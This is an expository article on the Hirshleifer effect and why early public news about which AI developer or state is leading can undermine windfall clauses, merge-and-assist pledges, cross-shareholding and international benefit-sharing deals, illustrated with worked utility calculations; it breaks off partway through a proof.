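# The Hirshleifer effect and benefit-sharing agreements among rival AI developers

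## How early public information can end mutual insurance

The Hirshleifer effect is the loss of mutually beneficial risk sharing when public information reveals an outcome before the parties have agreed to insure each other against it. Two parties may know that one of them will do well and the other badly. While neither knows which, both would agree to share. If reliable news of the outcome arrives before they sign, the one that will do well no longer has a reason to share. The effect is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

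Two farmers have planted fields on opposite banks of a river that will flood one side this spring, but nobody knows which. Both would benefit from agreeing that whoever's field stays dry will share the harvest with the other. Before they agree, the weather service correctly announces that the north bank will flood. The southern farmer now keeps the whole harvest, and the northern farmer has nothing. The forecast did not reduce the total harvest, but a month earlier both farmers would have paid to prevent its release.

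The idea matters for AI because a small number of companies and states are competing to build very capable systems, and much of the gain may go to whoever gets there first. Some proposals ask these rivals to make benefit-sharing agreements, in which an AI developer or a state commits to pass on part of its gains from AI to rivals or to the public. If rivals will agree to share only while each thinks it might lose, they must reach an agreement before any of them becomes confident of winning, and nobody knows when that will be. Whether this deadline exists depends on the details of the mechanism.

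### Gambles and sure amounts

A risk-averse party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists model this with a utility function, which assigns each amount of money a number for how much it is worth to the party. A gamble's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For a risk-averse party, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the function flattens as the amount grows. The square root has this shape, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Uncertainty* (2023), a set of introductory lecture notes, uses it as the example of risk aversion.

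Suppose a party with square-root utility faces a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The party gets a utility of 10 from 100 and 0 from nothing, so the toss has an expected utility of 5. A guaranteed 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is the party's certainty equivalent for the toss, the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as the gamble. The party would therefore swap the toss for any sure amount above 25, even though the toss pays 50 on average.

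No party will accept less than its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that is worth as much to it as its own gamble. The surplus from a deal is the total to be divided minus the sum of these minimums, and without a surplus the parties have nothing to negotiate about.

The value of an insurance deal also depends on when it is judged. In hindsight, a household that never has a fire wasted its fire insurance premiums, but it was still right to buy the policy. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the uncertainty resolves and *ex post* if it is made afterwards. The Hirshleifer effect is a claim about *ex ante* value, so it can hold even though the southern farmer, if asked in May, will say the forecast did no harm.

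The news is a public signal, meaning that all parties see it at the same time and interpret it in the same way. No party has private information or deceives another.

### What Hirshleifer argued

The Hirshleifer effect takes up only a small part of the paper it comes from, *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hirshleifer was mostly disputing the standard economic view that private markets produce too little research because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their ideas. He replied that an inventor can also profit by betting on the consequences of an idea before anyone else hears of it. Eli Whitney spent years trying, largely without success, to defend his 1794 patent on the cotton gin. He was also the first person with reason to expect changes in cotton prices and the value of cotton land, but he apparently made nothing from this knowledge.

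Hirshleifer separated two kinds of knowledge. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. Its only advantage is being first. Discovery means finding something that will stay hidden unless someone looks for it, such as the properties of a material. His example is an alloy with an extremely high melting point that would make fusion power cheap. If no such alloy can exist, nobody will ever announce it. If one can exist but nobody makes it, the result is the same, with no news and no cheap fusion power from the alloy.

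The contest between AI developers involves some foreknowledge and some discovery. Everyone will eventually see who came out ahead, so learning it early is foreknowledge. But a lead that exists only inside a laboratory may stay hidden until someone runs a test and publishes the result, which gives the rivals some control over when the news arrives. Hirshleifer thought his conclusions about public information in cases of foreknowledge also applied to discovery, so the distinction matters more for timing than for whether the effect can occur.

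Hirshleifer's main numerical example is a world with one good, corn. Each person has 100 units today and will have either 200 units (probability 0.6) or 80 units (probability 0.4) next year. People can trade claims to corn in a good year and claims to corn in a bad year. Suppose one person secretly learns that the good year is coming. Only she knows that her bad-year claims are worthless, so she sells them at the going price and buys good-year claims with the proceeds. She ends up with about 333 units next year instead of 200. Averaged over good and bad news, secret knowledge raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she speculates with her whole wealth before making the news public.

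If everybody gets the same news at once, prices adjust immediately, nobody can sell a worthless claim to a neighbour, and each person eats exactly the corn they would have eaten anyway. Expected utility is 9.54 with or without the news. So individuals have a strong incentive to spend real resources on finding out something that is worth nothing to the community as a whole. Most of the paper is about this gap between private and social value and what it implies for speculation, the resale of information and patents.

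Public news has zero value in the corn world, whereas the Hirshleifer effect involves a negative value. Everyone in that world is identical, so they all have good and bad years together and have no insurance to offer one another. The loss appears only about halfway through the paper, when Hirshleifer lets people hold different amounts in different states of the world, as the two farmers do. News released before any trading then enriches the people who happen to hold the right claims and impoverishes the rest. Since nobody can tell beforehand which group they will be in, the prospect of the announcement adds a second risk to the underlying one. Hirshleifer observed that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

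Hirshleifer discussed this loss of insurance in about two paragraphs, plus a few lines in the summary. He considered it more reasonable to assume that people have already made their trades when the news comes out, in which case the loss disappears, because trading and news are both more or less continuous. That assumption is fair for a working market in corn. But two rivals who have never signed an agreement with each other are in the situation he set aside as less realistic, so his side remark in a paper about patents can matter for them.

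### Two firms and one prize

Suppose firms A and B compete for a prize of 100. One will get all of it and the other nothing. Neither can now affect who wins or how large the prize is. Both have square-root utility. A wins with probability p.

Firm A's expected utility without a deal is p × √100 + (1 − p) × √0, which is 10p. The sure amount with that utility is (10p)², so A's certainty equivalent is 100p². By the same steps B's is 100(1 − p)². The surplus from a deal is whatever is left of the prize after both floors:

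100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 100(2p − 2p²) = **200p(1 − p)**

At even odds, the gamble is worth 25 to each firm, and the surplus from an agreement is 50. An even split guarantees each firm 50, twice the least it would accept, so both should sign immediately.

Now suppose a public signal arrives first and puts one firm's chance of winning at 80%. The favourite's floor rises to 64 and the other firm's drops to 4, so the surplus is 32. The favourite will refuse an even split, because a sure 50 is worth less to it than its own gamble. It starts refusing when its chance of winning passes about 71%, where 100p² reaches 50. A deal is still possible if it gives the favourite between 64 and 96. If the signal reveals the winner, the winner's floor is 100, the loser's is 0 and there is no surplus.

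The table shows the same two firms under signals of different strength. The last two columns assume that the firms equally divide any surplus that remains after the signal. Expected utility is the average of a firm's utility as the favourite and its utility as the other firm, since before the signal it is equally likely to be either.

| Favourite's chance after the signal | Favourite's floor | Other firm's floor | Surplus | Split after bargaining | Expected utility, seen from before the signal |
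|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 |
| 60% | 36 | 16 | 48 | 60 / 40 | 7.04 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 | 80 / 20 | 6.71 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 | 90 / 10 | 6.32 |
| 99% | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 99 / 1 | 5.47 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 0 | 5.00 |

The last column measures the harm. The surplus falls by 18, from 50 to 32, but part of that fall only reflects that less risk remains to insure once the signal is out. The firms have also lost protection against the signal itself. Before an 80% signal arrives, a firm that will bargain after it has an equal chance of getting 80 or 20, for an expected utility of (√80 + √20) / 2, or about 6.71. Signing an even split first gives √50, or about 7.07, for certain. A guaranteed 45 would provide a utility of 6.71, so each firm would give up as much as 5 to have the signal held back until they had signed. That 5 is the most each firm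 would contribute to the payment Hirshleifer describes to the knowledgeable outsider.

The conclusion does not depend on the firms dividing the surplus equally. If the favourite accepts the least it can without losing by the deal, it keeps 64 and hands over 36. The average of √64 and √36 is 7.00, still short of 7.07. If the favourite bargains hard and keeps 96, the average drops to 5.90. Every division that the favourite would accept after an 80% signal is worse for the two firms, judged from before the signal, than the even split they could have signed.

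Most of the loss also comes late, as the favourite goes from likely to nearly certain to win. A signal that moves the odds from 50% to 60% reduces the surplus only from 50 to 48. Rivals who have a rough idea of who is ahead are behind what could be called a partial veil of ignorance, since they know something, but not everything, about where they will end up. In this example, a partial veil preserves most of the value of a deal.

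### How general the result is

Green (1981), in *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets*, gave what he believed to be the first precise general statement of Hirshleifer's point. If strictly risk-averse parties can write contracts for every possible outcome, but can trade only after the news, at least one of them has a lower expected utility than if there had been no news. If they can trade such contracts before the news, and consume only after the outcome is known, the news makes no difference.

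The proof replaces what each party would end up with under each possible piece of news with the average of those outcomes. This is feasible because the total available is the same whatever the news. A risk-averse party prefers the average to the uncertain outcomes. In the two-firm case, each firm prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 80 or 20. Trading without news leads to an outcome that no such averaged arrangement can improve for everybody, so at least one party must do better there than it would after the news.

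Green's theorem has two limits that matter for real rivals. First, it guarantees only that someone loses, not that everyone does. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's demand looks like that of a single imaginary person who owns all the wealth. Two firms with the same square-root utility meet that condition, but many real pairs of rivals would not. Second, the theorem compares some news with no news. Green pointed out that once some news is out, adding more need not make anybody worse off on average. AI developers always know something about one another, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict whether the next piece of news will hurt them.

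The example depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the firms are risk averse. If each valued money in proportion to its amount, the floors at even odds would be 50 and 50, and insurance would create no surplus for early news to destroy. Risk aversion is open to doubt for companies, whose shareholders can spread their risks by also holding stock in the rival, but less so for a state that fears losing its security.

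For the signal to end mutual insurance, the firms must also not have signed an agreement yet. If they had already agreed to an even split and the contract held, the agreement would survive, even if the favourite was unhappy with it.

The argument that early public news does harm also assumes that no useful decision depends on it. Hirshleifer himself noted this exception. When he let the people in his corn example choose an investment that could pay off in good years or in bad years but not both, public news let all of them choose the right one, and that gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. Later economists call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect, and Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, treat the value of information as the net result of these two opposing effects. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value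 of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, found that when the available contracts cover only some of the risks, a change in information can leave everybody better off or everybody worse off. In some settings where parties can walk away from their contracts, public news helps them share risk.

The definition of a public signal also assumes that the firms agree about the odds. Suppose instead that each firm privately thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each then has a floor of 64, and a prize of 100 cannot cover the combined 128, so no deal is possible even before any news arrives. An announcement that persuaded both firms that A's chance is 80% and B's is 20% would then create a surplus of 32.

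Hirshleifer thought this kind of disagreement probably had more influence in practice than the wish to keep information from coming out. People who are confident in their own view expect to be proved right, so they will pay to bring the information out. His comparison was a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of information about which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 from being proved right would not stage the race alone, but several such owners would stage it together. Executives who are each convinced that their own company will win are much more like those owners than like the two farmers.

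### When only one side knows

The Hirshleifer effect is easily confused with adverse selection, a better-known way for information to spoil a market. In adverse selection, one side knows more than the other, and the less informed side backs away for fear of being exploited. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gives the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers assume the worst and offer low prices, and owners of good cars keep them. He also gives an example from health insurance. If genetic tests let customers learn their own risks while the law kept insurers from seeing the results, the people with the worst prospects would buy the most cover. Premiums would rise and healthier customers would leave, pushing premiums up again.

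Suppose that only firm A sees the signal, which puts its chance of winning at either 80% or 20%, and that B knows A has seen something but not what. The firms can still reach a deal, but on terms that heavily favour A. If B offers an even split, A will refuse when its chance is 80% and accept only when its chance is 20%. In that case B gives up a gamble worth 64 for a sure 50, so B should not offer an even split. B can instead offer A slightly more than 64 and keep slightly less than 36. A will accept that whatever it saw, and B still gets more than the 25 that its gamble is worth without knowing the signal.

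With a public signal, by contrast, B has no reason for suspicion. Both firms see that A has an 80% chance of winning and make the same calculation, but the even split still fails.

Adverse selection and the Hirshleifer effect call for opposite treatment. Disclosure is the natural remedy for adverse selection, since suspicion goes away when everyone can see the test results. But between rivals who have not yet insured each other, disclosure causes the Hirshleifer effect. A rule requiring AI developers to publish how capable their systems are would ease the suspicion, but if it came before any agreement, it could also remove the leader's reason to sign one.

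### The unveiling hazard

Bostrom also discusses the case in which everyone has the same information, and he extends it well beyond insurance. Some markets, and public support for some policies, depend on a shared veil of ignorance, and he uses the term "unveiling hazard" for the risk that lifting the veil can undermine them.

Bostrom reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different argument from Hirshleifer's. He writes that if insurance did nothing except reduce uncertainty, information that made the future predictable would remove both the need for insurance and the possibility of it, and nobody would be harmed. He thinks the harm arises because insurance also redistributes money. The lucky subsidise the unlucky, and selfish people join because they cannot tell which group they will be in. The example of the two firms suggests that his "no harm" verdict holds only after the news arrives.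 Before then, the subsidy from lucky to unlucky is exactly what both firms want to buy. In this case, the transfer that Bostrom treats as a matter of justice is the same one that Hirshleifer treats as a matter of risk.

The veil comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, class, race or religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant this as a thought experiment, not an actual event. The article contrasts it with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know everything about themselves. They still reach an agreement, but most of them sign away their equal political rights under a constitution that gives power to a small class of propertied men. As in the 80/20 split, the parties can still reach a bargain when they know who is strong, but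 that knowledge changes its terms.

John Harsanyi proposed another veil, behind which people reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. That leads to maximising average utility, whereas Rawls did not let his parties assign probabilities and arrived at principles that protect the worst off. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree fundamentally about moral ideals, with Rawls modelling reciprocity and Harsanyi impersonality, and that neither simply made an error in decision theory. The two firms at even odds are in Harsanyi's position, except that their ignorance is real and ends when the news comes out. A firm that knows it has won can still imagine that it hasn't, as a philosopher can at any time, but it no longer has a selfish reason to do so.

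Bostrom's category includes some cases that have nothing to do with insurance. One is a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or cheat each round. While they don't know how many rounds there will be, each has a reason to cooperate today to keep the other cooperating tomorrow. If they learn the number, both will cheat in the last round. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The players have no risk to pool, and they cheat because knowing when the game ends removes the future reward for cooperating.

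Bostrom's political examples are closer to the case of the two farmers. Wealthy people might support a social safety net partly because they could one day need it, and members of a majority might defend free speech and minority rights because they could one day be censored themselves. Bostrom treats knowledge of one's future position as a matter of degree, and he doesn't try to estimate how common such cases are. In the safety net example, he imagines elites who are certain that they, their children and their grandchildren will never need it, which is far more than any family knows today.

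## What AI developers and states might agree to share

Few proposals for sharing the gains from AI would have the winner pay the loser, as in the mutual insurance the two farmers wanted. Under a windfall clause, the winner's money goes to the public, and under a merge-and-assist pledge, a trailing developer helps the leading one. Proposals for states often come with conditions about safety or diplomatic support. Early news about the leader can destroy insurance only where a deal would otherwise have provided it, so the effect of such news depends on whom each arrangement insures, against what, and at whose expense.

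### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an AI firm's advance commitment to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. The phrase comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how a firm could sign one as a binding contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

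"The Windfall Clause" measures profits against gross world product, the combined annual output of every country, because a sum that would be extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy. It suggests annual pre-tax profits of 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. Its illustrative rates for sharing profits rise in brackets, like income tax rates.

| Part of the firm's annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part the firm gives away |
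|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

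*The Windfall Clause* (2020) found no firm in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only one in the 1% bracket, and Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. The small payments in the 1% bracket have a legal purpose, because a firm that has made them for years will find it harder to argue later that it never intended the contract to be binding.

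OpenAI adopted a related measure by capping what its shareholders could earn. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a way to share benefits and to remove the incentive to capture value without limit. Such a cap depends on each investor's return, so it can take effect long before a firm's profits are large relative to the world economy.

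The windfall clause would insure the public, including workers who lose their jobs to automation and countries that host no leading AI firm. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), a podcast interview, O'Keefe called it "a sort of insurance scheme" for the transition to advanced AI. He also appealed to the veil of ignorance, arguing that people who did not know whether they would be born in a country that industrialised early or late would have chosen to divide the gains from industry more equally than they are divided now. But the public pays no premium, and the shareholders of the firm that succeeds bear the whole cost.

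In return, the firm gets goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection from governments. A company that earned a windfall amid mass unemployment might face heavy taxes or expropriation, and O'Keefe and colleagues think this could cost it more than the clause would. They cite as a precedent Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, when it already knew how much it had gained, the company was worried about criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

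### Why its designers want early signatures

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a short conference paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, want the commitment in force before any individual firm has a serious prospect of such profits, partly because of what it would cost. For example, a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 would, if it succeeded, owe $488.12 billion every year from then on. At a 10% annual discount rate, the expected cost of that promise today is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

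The price is low because the windfall is both unlikely and distant. If the chance of a windfall were 50%, the same promise would cost about $32 billion. Even at a 1% chance, it would cost about $17 billion if payments began in 10 years instead of 41. News that advanced AI will arrive sooner therefore makes every firm more reluctant to sign, even if no one learns anything about who will lead.

In the longer 2020 version of "The Windfall Clause", O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because the clause becomes more costly to a firm once it has a clear prospect of windfall profits, which makes it less likely to sign. They don't mention Hirshleifer by name, but his effect implies the same deadline for signing.

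A known leader could be less free to sign as well as less willing, because company law requires directors to act in the company's interest. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were a reasonable award at the time. By the same logic, directors who sign when the windfall is imminent are making a very large gift and may breach their duty.

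Negotiating early should also be easier, while conditions are calm and before some parties have become much richer and others resentful. Taxing a windfall once it exists would mean fighting a firm with vast resources to lobby against the tax. Experiments also suggest that people give more when they promise in advance, though O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this may apply to executives but not to firms themselves.

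If firms become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, signing is evidence of weaker prospects. O'Keefe and colleagues use this inference to reassure firms that signing will not look like boasting. But a firm with good private news then has a reason not to sign, so adverse selection may mean that the signatories are the firms least likely to owe anything under the clause.

One of their suggested variations would help with this by letting a firm that is more likely to earn a windfall promise a smaller share of it, which would bring the expected cost back down. Similarly, the favourite in the two-firm example refuses an even split but accepts an 80/20 one. But the distributor would have to know the odds to set the right rate, and the firm would have a reason to exaggerate its chances.

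### What a donation is worth to a rival

A windfall clause pays the public, so it insures a losing rival only to the extent that the rival values the donations. In the example of two firms competing for a prize of 100 at even odds, each has an expected utility of 5 without a deal. If the winner gives 20 to the loser, each firm's expected utility rises to 6.71. If the winner gives 20 to the public instead, and neither firm values the donation, it falls to 4.47, so neither has an insurance reason to sign.

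If each firm values a donated dollar at 5 cents of its own money, whichever firm donates it, the clause breaks even. The winner then has the equivalent of 81 and the loser the equivalent of 1, and the average of their square roots is 5. Five cents is suspiciously low because the example assumes the loser has nothing else, which makes even a tiny benefit very valuable to it. If each firm had other assets worth 25, the break-even value would be about 33 cents.

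A public signal that a firm is likely to win raises the value it must place on donated money before it will sign a windfall clause. A firm with no other assets and an 80% chance of winning must value a donated dollar at about 36 cents, and one that is sure of winning must value it at a full dollar. Early news can therefore undermine a windfall clause, just as it can undermine a direct deal between rivals. Researchers have since examined this question with a formal model of the race. But the news doesn't weaken other motives for signing, such as recruiting staff or discouraging expropriation, because these don't depend on the firm thinking it might lose, and the threat of expropriation is greatest for a firm that is sure to win.

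How well the clause insures a rival also depends on who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a distributor should pay equal amounts to every country, pay per person or favour poorer states. The Foresight Institute's proposed *Windfall Trust* would hold the money on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. A rival laboratory whose staff care most about global poverty might consider that a good outcome even if they lose. But those payments would be close to worthless to the laboratory's investors, and a rival government would value mainly the money that reached its own citizens.

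### The merge-and-assist pledge

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

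OpenAI said it made the pledge for safety, because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. The pledge thus insures the public against an accident caused by haste, and requires OpenAI to give up its own chance of winning. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI has since abandoned the pledge.

The pledge is the reverse of insurance between rivals, because the losing developer helps the winning one and the Charter requires nothing in return. When developers know who is ahead, the likely loser therefore backs out, whereas in the two-firm example the likely winner does because it would have to pay. A confident leader can readily sign the pledge because it never expects to step aside. If the agreement also gave the helper a share of the eventual gains, the leader would again have something to lose, and early news could make either side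 refuse.

A merge-and-assist pledge also requires information about rivals that is hard to get during the race. Before OpenAI could start assisting another project, it would need to know that the project was ahead, how close it was to success, and how carefully it worked. Much of that evidence is inside the rival's laboratory. A windfall clause avoids this difficulty because a distributor can read a firm's profits in its accounts after the race is over, without comparing the firm with its rivals.

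So the information that rivals need to carry out an agreement also makes it harder to get them to sign one. They could avoid this problem by signing first, then testing their systems and publishing the results, from which each would learn what it must do. If they published before signing, one of them would learn from the results that it should not sign.

The Charter got only half of this order right, because OpenAI made the promise years ahead but left the specifics to agreements it would negotiate after a rival came close. OpenAI would have to settle questions such as who would control the merged project and whether its shareholders would receive anything when everyone already knew who was leading and it had little left to bargain with. The typical trigger does leave room for a deal, since a project with slightly better than even odds of success over two years might still fail, which would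 put OpenAI behind a partial veil of ignorance as it bargained.

### Sharing between states

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the benefits of AI. A state or company could share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or money.

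Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever they lack. A country that gets chips but has no engineers to use them may gain little. Some benefits are also easier to take back than others. A provider can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing at any time, which is useful if it fears misuse. But a country that wants protection against losing the race needs help that continues after it has lost. Publishing a model's trained parameters is a more durable commitment because it can't be undone, which also makes it more dangerous.

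Many reasons for sharing are unrelated to insurance between rivals. Dennis and colleagues list economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, meaning a nation's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. A rich state that shares for these reasons does not expect to need the same help later, so there is no mutual insurance for the Hirshleifer effect to destroy. Some geopolitical reasons amount to ordinary trade. For example, a leading state might offer AI technology to countries that accept its safety rules, as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under "Atoms for Peace" in the 1950s.

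Under the proposal closest to insurance, leading states would promise others part of their windfall, along with useful technology, so that these countries would lose less by falling behind and have less reason to pursue risky AI projects of their own. Trailing states would be insured against being left with nothing in return for holding back, and leaders would give up some of their gains to have fewer reckless competitors. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could backfire, because it narrows the gap and might tempt a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A promise to pay after the race avoids this problem but depends more on trust.

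They also consider what the United States might do with an extremely dominant position in AI. It could share some benefits with competitor states, under strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. That deal doesn't need a veil of ignorance, since the leader is already known and is sharing in return for stability. They expect it to face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with friendly countries, and they think sharing in general may be most contentious when AI is most strategically important.

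All these promises are hard to trust. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect this record to make potential recipients sceptical. No international court can reliably make a powerful state pay. A country that relied on such a promise and neglected its own AI industry could end up worse off than if it had been promised nothing.

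The United States and China could also promise each other a share of future resources while neither knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* examines this kind of deal, which closely resembles the bargain between the two farmers. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues instead for a leading AI laboratory that the two countries would set up and run together. If that laboratory won, neither country would have to hand over anything afterwards. The arrangement would no longer insure them if a purely national project overtook the laboratory.

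### Owning part of a rival

Firms can get a similar result by swapping shares. In *Cross-Ownership*, Snyder (2024) uses the term for companies or large investors owning stakes in other businesses, and points out that these stakes can change how competitors in the same industry behave. Suppose the two firms in the example swapped 20% of their shares while each had an even chance of winning. The winner's owners would keep 80 and the loser would receive 20, without the winner having to decide anything after the race.

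News that makes one firm more likely to win, but not certain to, changes the terms of such a swap without ruling it out. If a public signal gives firm A an 80% chance of winning, a share in A is worth four times as much on average as a share in B, so A will refuse to trade one for one. It could still trade 10% of itself for 40% of B, which would raise A's expected utility from 8 to 8.85 and B's from 2 to 4.08. If A is certain to win, B's shares are worthless and B has nothing to offer.

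Some stakes of this kind already exist. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, an opinion article, describes investments by Microsoft, Google and Amazon in laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also builds its own leading models, so a stake in a rival gives it some protection if the rival wins. But these investments go only one way, so they don't protect the laboratories if an investor wins.

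Proposals for wider sharing among companies are less developed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists "windfall allocation between companies" among possible ways to make the race less winner-takes-all. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI and that people and institutions around the world own shares in them. A rival or a worried government could then insure itself by buying shares. It would have to buy early, because once investors expect a particular company to win, that company's share price will already include most of the gain.

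A public fund could buy a stake in every company, so it wouldn't have to guess the winner. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version that would pay dividends across borders. Its value would rise with the value of AI companies, and presumably with the disruption they cause, so it would pay most when people most needed the money. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, a proposal by OpenAI apparently involves a public fund with 5% of every frontier laboratory. Like a windfall clause, such a fund would help a losing company only indirectly.

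Competition law could hinder some of these plans. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a fund that actively managed large stakes in several competing AI firms might attract antitrust scrutiny. Regulators worry that firms with a stake in each other's success will compete less, though some people who fear an AI race would want less competition.

The table compares the main arrangements. Its last column shows whether each one depends on the parties not knowing who will lead.

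| Arrangement | Beneficiary | Trigger | Enforceability | Dependence on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The public; a losing rival only as far as it values the donations | Annual profits above a set share of gross world product | A binding contract, but against one of the most powerful firms in the world | Strong at signing, because the cost rises with the firm's chances; weaker if it signs for goodwill or political protection |
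| Merge-and-assist pledge | The leading project, and the public if less haste means fewer accidents | A suitable rival comes close to AGI | Weak, with undefined conditions and details left for later | Needs uncertainty at signing and knowledge of the leader at performance |
| Leading state's promise to a trailing state | The trailing state, and the leader if the race becomes safer | The leader gains a windfall and the other state has held back | Weak, since no court can reliably compel a powerful state | Moderate, because a known leader may still pay for stability |
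| Mutual shareholding between rivals | Whichever firm loses | None; the shares gain value as the winner does | Fairly strong once the firms have exchanged shares | Strong at the time of the swap, none afterwards |
| Public fund with shares in every AI firm | The public | None; dividends rise with AI profits | Fairly strong once the fund owns the shares | Low, though shares cost more once investors expect large profits |

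## The case for agreeing before a leader is known

Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and most people are risk-averse about money. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) concluded from this, in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains would generally leave people better off. They made a similar point about power, noting that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

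Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replaces the two farmers with the United States and China. It argues that before either has built superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans), each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote that paper, developed the argument in Forethought's March 2026 paper on agreements made before AGI. The 2026 paper is the fullest statement of the case for signing early and includes a model whose assumptions readers can change.

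### A deal over 10,000 units

Moorhouse assumes that without a deal, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources or power. In the calculation, each side controls 10 units of resources today, and the winner would control 10,000 and the loser 1. Both sides agree that the United States has a probability p of winning, and both would keep any deal they signed.

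Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This makes both sides more risk-averse than the two firms with square-root utility. The winner ends up with 10,000 units, a utility of 4, and the loser with one unit, a utility of 0. Racing therefore gives the United States an expected utility of 4p and China 4(1 − p).

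The sure amount with a utility of 4p is 10^(4p), which is the American certainty equivalent, or floor. China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both floors:

**10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))**

At even odds, each side's floor is 100 units, so the surplus is 9,800. Any division that gives each side more than 1% is better for both than racing, and an even split gives each 50 times its floor. The surplus falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, to 3,688 at 95% and to 879 at 99%.

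The favourite accepts an even split until its chance of winning, p, reaches about 92%. Up to that point, the utility of a guaranteed 5,000 units, about 3.70, is more than its expected utility without a deal, 4p. For the two firms with square-root utility, the limit was 71%. Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but at 99% the favourite would demand at least 91% of the total, while the other side would settle for about 0.01%.

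### Why delay reduces the surplus

Moorhouse shows that news shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the current odds. A trailing side might still hope to gain by waiting, because some news can move the odds towards 50%, which increases the surplus.

The proof has two steps. First, p is a martingale, which means the best forecast of tomorrow's probability is today's. If both sides expected tomorrow's news to favour the United States, they would already have raised p. Second, the surplus is concave in p, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is negative at every p. On a graph of the surplus, the average height of any two points is therefore lower than the height of the curve midway between them. Uncertain news about p therefore lowers the expected surplus.

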